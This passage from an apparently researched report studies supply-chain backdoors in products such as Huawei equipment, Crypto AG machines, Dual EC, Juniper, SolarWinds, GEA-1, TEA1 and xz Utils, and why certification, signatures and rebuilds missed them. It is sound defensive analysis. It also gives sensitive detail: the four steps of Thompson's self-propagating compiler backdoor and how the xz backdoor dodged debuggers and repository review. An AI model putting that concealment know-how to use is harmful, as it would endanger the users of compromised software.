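Huawei's *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report* said that the company's equipment contained no malware and that its safeguards would stop anyone from installing an altered update. It added that two Australian operators, Optus and TPG, had denied knowing of any such incident, and that Bloomberg had cited no independent security experts. Nobody has published the code or named the affected operator with evidence that outsiders can check. Even if Bloomberg's account is true, Huawei's management may not have known. The case would then resemble the supply-chain compromise at SolarWinds, except that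 the intruders would have had people inside Huawei.

### What the British inspectors found

Britain's inspections are the best public evidence about Huawei's code. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. After a UK Government review recommended closer supervision, an oversight board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

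The HCSEC Oversight Board told the government in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced any risks to national security. Two years later, the board could give only "limited assurance" (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*).

The inspectors did not know whether the source code they examined was the code used to build the compiled programs running on the networks. To check, they had to compile the source themselves and confirm that the result was equivalent to Huawei's program. Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the code.

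In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the centre had matched the compiled software to its source code for just one product, in a version that no British operator could install. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools produced different results each time. Until Huawei fixed these problems, reading the source code could not rule out a change made during compilation, the method intruders used to put a backdoor in SolarWinds' software.

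The code the inspectors could read was of poor quality. In 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, including default passwords, weak cryptography and basic programming errors that could let an outsider crash the equipment or take it over. The board concluded that Huawei had "serious and systematic defects" in its engineering. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board saw no detailed plan.

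*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020) reports that the next year inspectors found critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line connections, and operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei's repair introduced a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. The board saw this as a sign of a "complete lack of security awareness", though a saboteur might well want such a command. In at least one case that year, the inspectors delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw so that British operators could deal with it first.

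By the end of 2019 the inspectors had made some progress, matching eight product builds to their source code. But they still had to examine five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station for just four operators, and Huawei could not show that it sold the same versions abroad. An inspection in Banbury was therefore weak evidence about equipment in other countries.

In both reports, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, said it did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It also knew of no case of anyone exploiting them in Britain. This judgement counts in Huawei's favour, because the NCSC had access to secret intelligence as well as the code. But it applies only to the flaws that the inspectors had found. Sloppy code also makes a deliberate error easy to hide, because it would look like the several hundred accidental ones.

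The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* acknowledged that Huawei had fixed specific problems but found "no overall improvement" in quality. Huawei emphasised the praise in its reply to Capacity, a telecom magazine. IT World Canada noted that the board did not say whether the inspectors had found backdoors.

That was the last report to appear for years. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a *Telegraph* claim that Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister, had shelved the next one. The government later closed the board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The public therefore knows little about the quality of Huawei's more recent code.

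### The NSA inside Huawei

In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, based on the Snowden documents, that the NSA had looked for evidence by breaking into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The operation, codenamed Shotgiant, gave the agency internal emails, including some of Ren's, and the source code of some products.

One aim was to find out whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military. The *Times* noted that the documents it had seen did not answer this question. In October 2012, Reuters reported that an 18-month White House review had found no clear evidence that Huawei spied for China, although the reviewers thought that flaws in its equipment made it risky. These results are stronger evidence than a denial from Huawei, because the investigators wanted to find proof and had unusual access. But the leaked documents were only a sample, and an agency that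 found proof might keep it secret to protect its source.

The NSA also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's products so that it could spy on the countries and companies that bought them. This US plan is the only secret plan to exploit Huawei equipment that the public knows about from the responsible agency's own leaked documents, but it does not rule out that Huawei works for China.

### Should governments exclude a supplier without proof?

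Supporters of a ban argue that a buyer should not need as much proof as a criminal court would. A network operator chooses a supplier for a decade or more and has to accept its updates throughout. An inspection today cannot detect an update that Beijing might order during a future crisis, and the operator could not switch suppliers in time because replacing thousands of base stations takes years.

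Countries have also disagreed about whether they can contain the risk. In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of its 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the outer parts, such as base stations. In 2018 Mike Burgess, then head of Australia's signals intelligence agency, had argued that the distinction between the core and the outer parts no longer holds in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it.

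The cost of a ban is easier to estimate than the risk. Replacing Chinese equipment in Europe would cost up to €40 billion, according to an estimate from the mobile industry's association, GSMA, cited by an executive of the Austrian operator Magenta in Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile shutdown of Europe's networks would cost €1 trillion and that removing the equipment would eliminate that danger. Removal would then be worth €40 billion if the chance of a shutdown was at least 4%. But a ban might remove only part of the danger.

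Magenta, an Austrian operator, opposes exclusion by country of origin and wants objective certification instead. Drei, another Austrian operator, told Xinhua that replacing its equipment would cost several hundred million euros and take years. The heads of 17 European operators warned that the expense could use up money needed for 5G and 6G networks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, and the operators have an interest in a wide choice of cheap suppliers. The operators are probably right that replacement would be slow, but that is also a reason to start before any proof appears.

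China regards the bans as protectionism. At the World Trade Organization in June 2026, it objected that the EU's plans would exclude companies because of where they came from (Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026)). The European companies Nokia and Ericsson would certainly gain from a ban, which gives some supporters a commercial motive but doesn't make the security argument wrong.

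A better objection is that other makers' equipment is vulnerable too. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the interception functions of Ericsson switches to tap the phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister. In 2024 US agencies disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecom companies and copied call records and information about police wiretaps, even though the United States had spent years keeping Huawei out of its main networks. A ban on Huawei can close one route for spying, but a state that can break into other makers' equipment can still spy through that.

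Ordinary accidents can also raise suspicion about Chinese equipment. In June 2026, a failure of the German railway's radio system stopped trains across the country. WinFuture's *Nach Bahn-Chaos* (2026) attributes the failure to a maintenance error, but the failure still prompted calls to remove Chinese technology from critical infrastructure.

### Bans up to late 2026

| Country | Main measures against Huawei |
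| --- | --- |
| Australia | Kept it out of the national broadband network in 2012 and out of 5G in 2018 |
| United States | Barred it from the telecom supply chain in 2020 |
| Britain | Ordered its removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
| Germany | Agreed with operators in 2024 to remove it from the 5G core by the end of 2026; considering a wider ban |
| Spain | Still allows it in mobile networks |

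None of these governments justified its decision by publishing details of a backdoor. Australia's 2018 rule targeted suppliers that a foreign government could direct in ways that conflict with Australian law. Britain changed its policy in July 2020 because new American sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips. Huawei would have to redesign its products with other parts, and the NCSC doubted that it could still adequately check some of the redesigned products. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* also links the ban to this uncertainty about the supply chain.

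Britain has gone further with surveillance equipment such as cameras. The security minister told Parliament in *China-manufactured Surveillance Equipment* (Jarvis, 2025) that government departments have been under instructions since November 2022 to stop installing such equipment at sensitive sites if its maker is subject to China's National Intelligence Law. The rule applies regardless of what an inspection of the equipment might find.

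Germany may widen its restrictions. In November 2026, *Handelsblatt* reported that the federal network agency was considering classing 5G base stations as especially sensitive components, which could affect Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker (Semlali, *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, 2026). Spain, by contrast, had decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026).

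The European Union has been trying to replace this patchwork with common rules. Its 5G Security Toolbox of 2020 left the decisions to national governments, and by mid-2023 only ten member states had restricted or banned Huawei. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) calls the natural next step. Under the draft, once the EU publishes a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). National governments have since asked for a more flexible deadline (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

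The draft would also have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Member states dropped this power around the end of November 2026 because they feared Chinese retaliation, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026). They kept the power to ban individual companies, so Huawei could still be excluded. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat. Governments weigh trade as well as security, so neither a ban nor the absence of one is good evidence about what is in the equipment.

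### What a missing proof can settle

Failing to find a backdoor is evidence that there isn't one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one. If 50 of 100 suppliers had hidden a backdoor and inspectors could find 30% of backdoors, they would catch 15 suppliers. Of the 85 that passed, 35 would still have a backdoor, or about 41%. If the inspectors could find 90% of backdoors, only 5 of the 55 that passed would have one, or about 9%. Nobody knows the real detection rate for Huawei, and the British inspectors spent years unable to confirm that they were reading the code that the networks ran.

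The public evidence supports two conclusions: China probably could compel Huawei to help it, and Huawei sold equipment that a skilled attacker could exploit. The claim that Huawei has knowingly given China access remains a suspicion. It would be a mistake to treat the lack of proof as a sign that Huawei hides its backdoors well, because no inspection could then count in the company's favour, and the same reasoning would make any supplier look guilty.

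Some of that suspicion could be tested. If Australia published the malicious update from 2012, outside researchers could check what the update did and whether it carried Huawei's digital signature. The United States could release technical details of the interception access it described in 2020. Huawei has a harder task, because it would have to let independent inspectors match every update to its source code, and even that could not show how the company would respond to a future order.

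## How long did the secrets last, and how many customers did they reach?

Only four of the six cases have both a known start date and a public confirmation: Crypto AG, ANOM, Juniper and SolarWinds. Their secrets lasted from nine months to almost fifty years. In the table, each start date is when the compromised product first reached customers, except for Crypto AG, where it is when the CIA and BND bought the company.

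| Case | Start | First substantiated public suspicion | Public confirmation | Received the product | Ran the compromised version | Exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crypto AG | June 1970 | December 1995 | February 2020 | More than 120 countries | About 100 countries, apparently including buyers of other makers' devices | 62 countries and the UN named as targets |
| ANOM | October 2018 | March 2021, in an anonymous blog post | June 2021 | More than 12,000 devices | All of them | Nearly all |
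| Dual EC | 2004 in RSA's toolkit, June 2006 as a NIST standard | August 2007 | None | Unknown; dozens of products included it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Juniper (altered Q) | August 2012 | December 2015 | December 2015 | Unknown | Unknown; 12 US agencies were affected | Unknown |
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | December 2020 | December 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Unknown | About 100 |
| Huawei | No compromise shown | Several allegations, none demonstrated | None | Operates in more than 170 countries | None shown | None shown |

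We can't give a duration for Huawei because nobody has shown that a secret compromise ever began. For Dual EC, if the NSA kept the secret number, the backdoor went about three years without substantiated public suspicion, counting from RSA's adoption of the algorithm, or 14 months from the NIST standard.

### How much the dates depend on judgement

Crypto AG's secret lasted nearly 50 years if measured to the leak of its owners' histories, but only 25 if measured to the *Baltimore Sun* article. The article seems the best choice for first substantiated suspicion because its reporter had minutes showing that an NSA cryptographer attended a design meeting, though the minutes did not show who owned the company.

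A looser standard gives a much earlier date. Dover and Aldrich trace the first fragments of the story to Ronald Clark's 1977 biography of William Friedman, which speculated about Friedman's trips to Europe in the 1950s. Two pages of James Bamford's 1982 book then pointed to the Crypto AG factory. In 1960, two NSA defectors had already told a Moscow press conference that the United States was reading the messages of Italy, Turkey, Yugoslavia and others. That was ten years before the purchase, so counting such a general warning would date the suspicion to before the compromise.

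By the 2000s the accusation was easy to find. Schneier (2008) made it in the title of *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, twelve years before it was confirmed. Any government looking into the risk could have read about it, so 50 years better describes how long the owners could deny the arrangement than how long customers had no warning.

How long a secret lasted also depends on the starting date. Crypto AG's lasted 59 years if counted from the CIA's written licence of 1960, though for part of that time the company was mostly withholding strong machines rather than selling rigged ones. The SolarWinds secret lasted nine months if counted from the first compromised update, and nearly two years if counted from the break-in.

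### What the customer counts can and cannot tell

The three counts of reach are complete only for ANOM, where the FBI ran the whole network. For Juniper, they are still almost entirely unknown eleven years after the company announced the breach, and they may remain so because the decryption left no trace.

The customer counts also use different units. Crypto AG's count is 120 countries, whose governments might each own hundreds of machines, while ANOM's is 12,000 phones, each usually belonging to one person. The counts therefore do not show which product reached more people.

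Customers may also buy a product and not use it. According to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, Nigeria bought a large shipment of Crypto AG machines, but two years later the agencies were still getting no intelligence from them. A company representative investigated and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging. Other customers kept using the products for a long time. In 2020, two years after the CIA had sold the company's assets, more than a dozen countries still used them. A product can thus stay in use after its secret owner has given it up, and even after the press has exposed it.

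### Does owning the maker keep a secret longer than breaking in?

The Crypto AG case suggests that a secret lasts longer when the principal controls the vendor, because Crypto AG's owners could handle complaints from inside the company. But ANOM was also under its principal's control from the start, and its secret lasted two years and eight months, less than the three years and four months that the altered constant stayed in Juniper's firewalls.

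ANOM is a poor test of the idea because the FBI chose when to end the operation, and the secret might otherwise have lasted longer. Without ANOM, though, the comparison is between only one owned company and two intrusions.

The average also depends heavily on Crypto AG. The four confirmed secrets lasted about 14 years on average, but just over two years without that case. Even if both owned products had outlasted both intrusions, this would have been weak evidence of a pattern. The result would have had a one-in-six probability of arising by chance, because there are six ways to choose which two of four cases last longest.

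Crypto AG also differs from the other three in ways unrelated to ownership. It sold sealed hardware to governments at a time when few people outside the intelligence services studied cryptography. SolarWinds and Juniper distributed software that outside researchers could download and take apart. We can't tell from one company how much of the 50 years was due to ownership and how much to these differences.

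### Does a wider reach shorten the secret?

In theory, a secret should come out sooner when the attacker exploits more customers. Suppose each exploited customer independently has a 1% chance per year of noticing the intrusion and making it public. With 10 exploited customers, the secret has a 90% chance of surviving the year. With 100 it has a 37% chance, and with 1,000 it has almost no chance. An attacker who wants to stay hidden should therefore exploit only a few of the customers who receive the product, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

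The table doesn't clearly support the prediction. SolarWinds fits it, since the backdoor was discovered within months of reaching thousands of customers, but in the Crypto AG case the agencies read the messages of dozens of governments for decades.

The most likely explanation is that customers are much more likely to notice a flaw than to tell the public about it. Several of Crypto AG's customers found real flaws, but they took their complaints to the company. A government has little reason to announce that its codes are weak, and some governments were more concerned about other adversaries. Dover and Aldrich write that Pakistani officials worried more about India reading their messages than about the United States doing so. By contrast, a security company that finds a backdoor in a supplier's product can gain customers by publishing the discovery.

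The assumption that customers detect backdoors independently is also doubtful, because they often rely on the same few security firms and the same certificates. If one customer misses a backdoor, the others are likely to miss it for the same reason.

### The compromises nobody has found

The table includes only compromises that someone has exposed or at least suspected. Those still secret are likely to be better hidden, so an average of the known cases can be far too low.

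Suppose intelligence services planted 100 backdoors 30 years ago. Every year, each backdoor that is still hidden has the same chance of being exposed, and the average backdoor stays hidden for 40 years (an exponential distribution). After 30 years, about 53 of the 100 have been exposed. Those 53 stayed hidden for 13 years on average, so a historian who studied only them would estimate the average lifetime of a backdoor at about a third of the true figure.

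The calculation is short. Call the true average *M* and the period we can look back over *W*. The share exposed by now is 1 − exp(−*W*/*M*), where exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. For *M* = 40 and *W* = 30, this is about 0.53. The other 0.47 have already lasted 30 years. Because their yearly risk never changes, they will last another 40 on average, or 70 in all. The two groups together must average 40 years:

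40 = 0.53 × (average of the exposed) + 0.47 × 70

Solving this gives about 13 years. In general, the average among the exposed cases is

*M* − *W*/(exp(*W*/*M*) − 1)

Trying other values of *M* shows a worse problem:

| True average lifetime | Exposed after 30 years | Average lifetime among those exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 95% | 8.4 years |
| 40 years | 53% | 13.1 years |
| 100 years | 26% | 14.3 years |
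| 1,000 years | 3% | 14.9 years |

If secrets last longer on average than the period we can look back over, the average for exposed cases hardly depends on how much longer. Here it can never exceed 15 years, half of that period. A historian who found an average of 14 years could not tell whether most backdoors are eventually exposed or almost none are. Knowing the share exposed would settle the question, but nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many backdoors there were.

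The example generously assumes that every backdoor has had 30 years to become public. If the services had instead planted them at a steady rate over those 30 years, many would be too new to have stayed secret for long. Only about 30% would be public by now, and those would have lasted about nine years on average.

A real secret's yearly risk of exposure isn't constant. It may fall as employees who know the secret die, or rise when an archive opens or a new method of analysis appears. The record is also biased in the other direction, toward long-lived secrets, because a company that finds a backdoor within a week may remove it without telling anyone, and historians prefer dramatic cases. Crypto AG is famous partly because its secret lasted so long. The calculation therefore shows how large the error could be, but can't give a corrected figure.

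Some evidence suggests that the table omits real cases. According to the Daily Herald, former Western intelligence officials said the CIA used money from Crypto AG to secretly buy a second encryption firm and to prop up a third. Crypto Museum lists three secretly owned companies, one of which has still not been publicly named. Dover and Aldrich also report that their interviews suggested the CIA had pressed American computer makers by 1996 to put weaknesses in desktop machines, but this is only a suspicion based on private information.

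### Two ciphers with hidden weaknesses

GEA-1 and TEA1, two ciphers from the 1990s, were identified as compromised only decades later. Both came from the European standards body ETSI, which kept their workings secret.

The GEA-1 cipher encrypted data sent between phones and base stations over GPRS, the system that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. ETSI's experts designed the cipher in 1998 with a 64-bit key. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that GEA-1 was only as strong as a 40-bit cipher.

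GEA-1's weakness is in how it fills its three shift registers, which have 31, 32 and 33 cells. The cipher calculates a 64-bit string from the key and uses it to set their starting states. Each register can start in any state, but the first and third, which have 64 cells between them, have only 2^40 possible combinations of starting states instead of nearly 2^64. An attacker can try all of these using a precomputed 44.5-gigabyte table and needs to know only 65 bits of the key stream.

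To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers wired the two registers at random a million times, and never came close to so large a loss. If every random design had the same chance of such a flaw, finding none in a million would put that chance below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. Amzaleg and Dinur also presume that the designers hid the weakness on purpose, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

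TEA1 is one of the ciphers for TETRA, a radio system used by police forces and others. In July 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue announced that TEA1 had a backdoor that reduces its 80-bit key to one an ordinary computer can find in minutes. According to Crypto Museum, the effective key has only 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities.

Export rules probably explain both weaknesses. According to ETSI's report on GEA-1, the cipher had to be exportable and should be as strong as export rules allowed. Its successor, GEA-2, came about a year later, after governments had eased the rules, and Beierle and colleagues did not find the same flaw in it. One of TEA1's developers says the shorter key was a condition for export approval. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that ETSI disputes the word "backdoor" for the same reason.

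Export controls explain why the ciphers were weak, but not why they appeared strong. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that TEA1 could have met the rules with an openly 32-bit key. Buyers would then have known how weak it was. A deliberate weakness concealed by the advertised key length is a backdoor under the definition used for the other cases, even if the designers were only following the law. Export controls are also hard to separate from espionage, since a government may limit the strength of exported ciphers to keep foreign messages readable.

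Nobody has published a count of the users exposed to either weakness. In 2011 most mobile operators encrypted GPRS traffic with GEA-1 or GEA-2, and some did not encrypt it at all. Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* lists pipelines, railway signalling, airports and the electric grid among the uses of TEA1. She also objects that such operators often can't afford to add their own encryption, and that ETSI licenses the stronger TEA2 only to European public safety authorities.

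How long the secret lasted again depends on the endpoint. Nohl and Melette reverse-engineered GEA-1 and demonstrated an attack on stage in 2011, 13 years after its design, but did not publish the details. The full analysis came ten years later, in 2021. ETSI had barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. After the 2021 analysis, it decided that future smartphones should drop GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

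TEA1's weakness stayed out of public view for more than two decades, although a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 had hinted at it. The cable, cited in Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023), was about Italian TETRA radios for Iran and described their encryption as "less than 40-bits". The diplomats apparently knew that the exported version was weak 17 years before Midnight Blue told other users.

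## What exposed the compromised products, and which checks missed them?

Juniper was the only maker whose own checks exposed a compromise of its product. The other compromises came to light through outside researchers, leaked papers, a victim's investigation or, for ANOM, the FBI's own announcement. Some of the compromised products had passed official tests or carried valid digital signatures.

### First warnings and final proof

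The first warning often came years before the evidence that convinced the public, and usually from a different source. The table also includes xz Utils, a free compression tool that was backdoored in 2024.

| Case | First warning | What convinced the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crypto AG | Customers who found weak ciphers by 1974, then an employee who went to the police in 1977 | The owners' leaked histories, 2020 |
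| ANOM | An outsider who tested a phone, March 2021 | Disclosure by the FBI, June 2021 |
| Dual EC | Outside cryptographers, publicly in 2007 | Leaked NSA documents, 2013 |
| Juniper | The company's own code review, 2015 | The company's announcement and outside analysis, 2015 |
| SolarWinds | Justice Department staff who saw odd traffic, May 2020 | FireEye's investigation of its own breach, December 2020 |
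| GEA-1 | Outside researchers, 2011 | A full analysis by other researchers, 2021 |
| TEA1 | An American diplomatic cable written in 2006 | Outside researchers, 2023 |
| xz Utils | An engineer who investigated slow logins, 2024 | The same engineer's report |
| Huawei | Officials, journalists and inspectors | Nothing so far |

The mathematical case against Dual EC was as strong in 2007 as in 2013, but Checkoway and colleagues credit press reports in 2013 with getting NIST to withdraw its recommendation. Even people who had heard the warnings added the generator to their software. The developers of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, admit in a notice about their faulty version of Dual EC that they knew of its "dubious reputation". They included it because a sponsor had paid them to implement everything in the standard.

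GEA-1 was exposed without a leak, probably because anyone who understood the cipher's weakness could break it. With Dual EC, only someone who held the secret number could break a real connection. Outsiders could show the danger but not a working attack on the standard's own constants, so the remaining evidence had to come from documents. Documents were also needed to expose Crypto AG, whose customers accepted technical excuses for twenty years. Several of them suspended contracts around the time a newspaper obtained the minutes of a meeting.

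Outside experts also need something to examine. They could download and take apart the software from Juniper and SolarWinds, but according to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), that option is almost unavailable for AI models.

### What a government certificate covers

US federal agencies may protect sensitive information only with cryptographic modules that NIST has validated under the FIPS 140 standard. A module is the part of a product that does the encryption, or sometimes the whole product.

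The maker must first get its algorithms tested. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* explains that a server generates inputs, the maker's software processes them, and the server checks the outputs. NIST never receives the software. An accredited laboratory then tests the module against the rest of the standard.

These tests check whether the software follows the specification. If the specification contains the backdoor, correct software will contain it too. In the small-number version of Dual EC, the state 7 should produce the output 17, because 5^7 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. A product that outputs 17 passes, whether or not someone holds the secret number 3. If a careful maker replaces the suspect constant 5 with an openly chosen 7, its product fails the test because it outputs 5, the remainder of 7^7 divided by 23.

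OpenSSL's developers asked their test laboratory whether they could choose their own points for Dual EC, and the laboratory told them certification required the suspect ones.

OpenSSL's version of the Dual EC generator worked only in test mode, yet it passed the algorithm tests several hundred times. The developers could not easily correct it afterwards, because any change to a certified module, even to repair a severe flaw, required formal retesting and review. A validation took about a year on average.

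The laboratory that certified Juniper's firewalls missed that the approved random number generator never ran. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that a coverage analysis, which records the parts of a program that run, might have caught this. They note that no test of the output could have revealed the intruder's new constant, whereas observational testing did detect the Debian error of 2006. The affected Debian machines could make so few different keys that the error could be detected from the keys alone.

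NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* warns that FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, has no requirements about a supplier's ownership, reputation or supply chain, and leaves buyers to consider them. A company secretly owned by intelligence agencies, as Crypto AG was, could therefore get a certificate honestly if its products met the standard.

### What a signature proves

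A valid signature protects customers only against changes made to an update after the company signs it. According to NIST (2018), the signature also identifies who controlled the code at the time of signing.

At SolarWinds, the intruders inserted their backdoor before the company signed its software, so it signed the backdoor along with its own code. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* puts the backdoor at almost 4,000 lines of code.

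The signature may even have helped the intruders. Huntress' *Supply Chain Exploitation of SolarWinds Orion Software* notes that a file signed by SolarWinds could get past antivirus programs. On the morning after FireEye's disclosure, only one of 67 antivirus engines flagged the compromised file as malicious. A signature offers even less protection against a dishonest maker, who can sign a rigged product with a genuine key.

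### Rebuilding a program from its source

Customers usually receive a compiled program, which people cannot easily read, and have to trust that it matches the source code. Reproducible builds let them check that it does. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy, according to the standard definition in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*.

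Compiling the same source code twice can produce different programs, because a compiled program may include the time of the build or the name of a folder on the programmer's computer. Developers have to remove all such details or make them identical in every build. Several independent groups can then build the program and compare results. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* recommends treating any version that differs as suspect. To fool this comparison, an attacker would have to compromise most of the groups.

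In May 2026, Debian's software began keeping new packages out of the next release if they cannot be reproduced, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026). It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible.

Rebuilding Orion from SolarWinds' repository would have produced a program without the backdoor, and the difference from the shipped version would have been obvious. But only SolarWinds could have done this, because Orion's source code was private. The company now compares builds. According to SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development*, it also destroys each build environment after use, so an intruder can't remain in one.

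Rebuilding Juniper's program from source would not have exposed the compromise. The intruder had changed the constant in the source code, so the rebuilt program would have matched the shipped one. The same check would have missed Dual EC's backdoor, which was in the published design.

### Thompson's compiler

A rebuild also depends on the compiler, which is itself a program that someone had to compile. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean:

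1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source could still notice this.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
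4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source. From now on, the installed compiler puts them back every time someone compiles the clean version.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now innocent, and the secret password still works.

Thompson gave a harmless example of how a compiler can pass on something its source doesn't contain. Programmers write "\v" for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. Someone has to put the number 11 in the compiler's source once. After that, the source can define "\v" as "\v", because the existing compiler contains the number and copies it into the next one.

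Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect you from a program that comes from people you don't trust. Rebuilding the program independently would not expose the tampering if everyone used the same infected compiler, because their results would match.

One defence is to build the compiler up from a program small enough for a person to check. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, describes how developers have built a modern compiler this way, in many stages, from a 357-byte program. This does not rule out backdoors in the hardware, which Thompson expected to be the hardest to find.

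None of the compromises in the table is known to have used Thompson's method. The method would be difficult to sustain, because the hidden code must still recognise the compiler and the login program after programmers rewrite them. The attackers in these cases also had easier options.

### Half a second

The xz Utils backdoor shows how much detection can depend on an attacker's small mistakes. Linux systems use xz to unpack software. Over about three years, someone calling themselves Jia Tan made useful contributions to the project and became one of its maintainers. According to Malka, the same person had also used several other identities to press the main maintainer to accept help.

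Jia Tan then released two versions of xz that contained a backdoor. On the Linux systems it targeted, the backdoor altered ssh, the usual program for logging in to a computer remotely, so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine.

Most of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, a source code package that Jia Tan prepared and signed, and that many Linux distributors used. A volunteer who read the repository would not have seen the script.

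Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor after noticing during routine speed tests that failed ssh logins were using a lot of processor time, according to TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor*. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured about 0.3 seconds for a failed login without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024.

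Luck played a large part in exposing the xz backdoor. The delay came from a slow search that the backdoor ran each time ssh started, and a faster search might not have caused a noticeable delay. Jia Tan had already tried to remove the memory errors in the second compromised release. Freund was also using a development version of Debian that included a compromised release, which most Linux users had not yet received.

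But an ordinary user would probably have ignored a half-second delay. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, also had to get past countermeasures. The backdoor checked for some debugging tools, and the delay at first disappeared when he started ssh by hand.

Side effects can expose a backdoor only if it does something extra. ANOM's phones sent additional traffic, and the SolarWinds intruders registered a second phone at FireEye. The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls added no delay or traffic, and it went undetected for more than three years.

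An ordinary reproducible build would have missed the xz backdoor if everyone had started from the same compromised archive. Differences between the archive and the repository would not have proved tampering, because maintainers often add harmless files, such as manuals, to the archive. Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, proposed building xz once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the compiled results.

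When Malka tried this on a backdoored version, the two results were identical. The backdoor activated only during package builds for Debian or systems related to Red Hat, so it was not added to the program on NixOS. After he changed one setting to imitate a Red Hat build, the library built from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger than the one built from the repository. The method therefore works only if the tester's computer meets the conditions that the attacker chose.

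### Who paid for it?

Customers did not always abandon a product after it was exposed. Some countries kept their Crypto AG machines long after the *Baltimore Sun* article. When a maker could offer a repair, customers had a reason to keep the product, though some, such as the US agencies with Juniper firewalls, were slow to install the repair. Agencies that ran Orion had less choice, because CISA ordered them to disconnect it at once. Governments have shut Huawei out of whole national markets without proof of a backdoor.

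The people who planted the backdoors have mostly escaped punishment. No one is publicly known to have been convicted of planting those in Crypto AG's machines, Juniper's firewalls, SolarWinds' Orion or xz, and the identity of Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor, is not publicly known. The United States could respond to the SolarWinds operation only with sanctions and expulsions.

Regulators could more easily reach the companies that the intruders had attacked. The SEC penalised four of them but dropped its case against SolarWinds itself. *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (SEC, 2025) attributes the dismissal to "the exercise of its discretion", which leaves open whether the SEC still believed its allegations.

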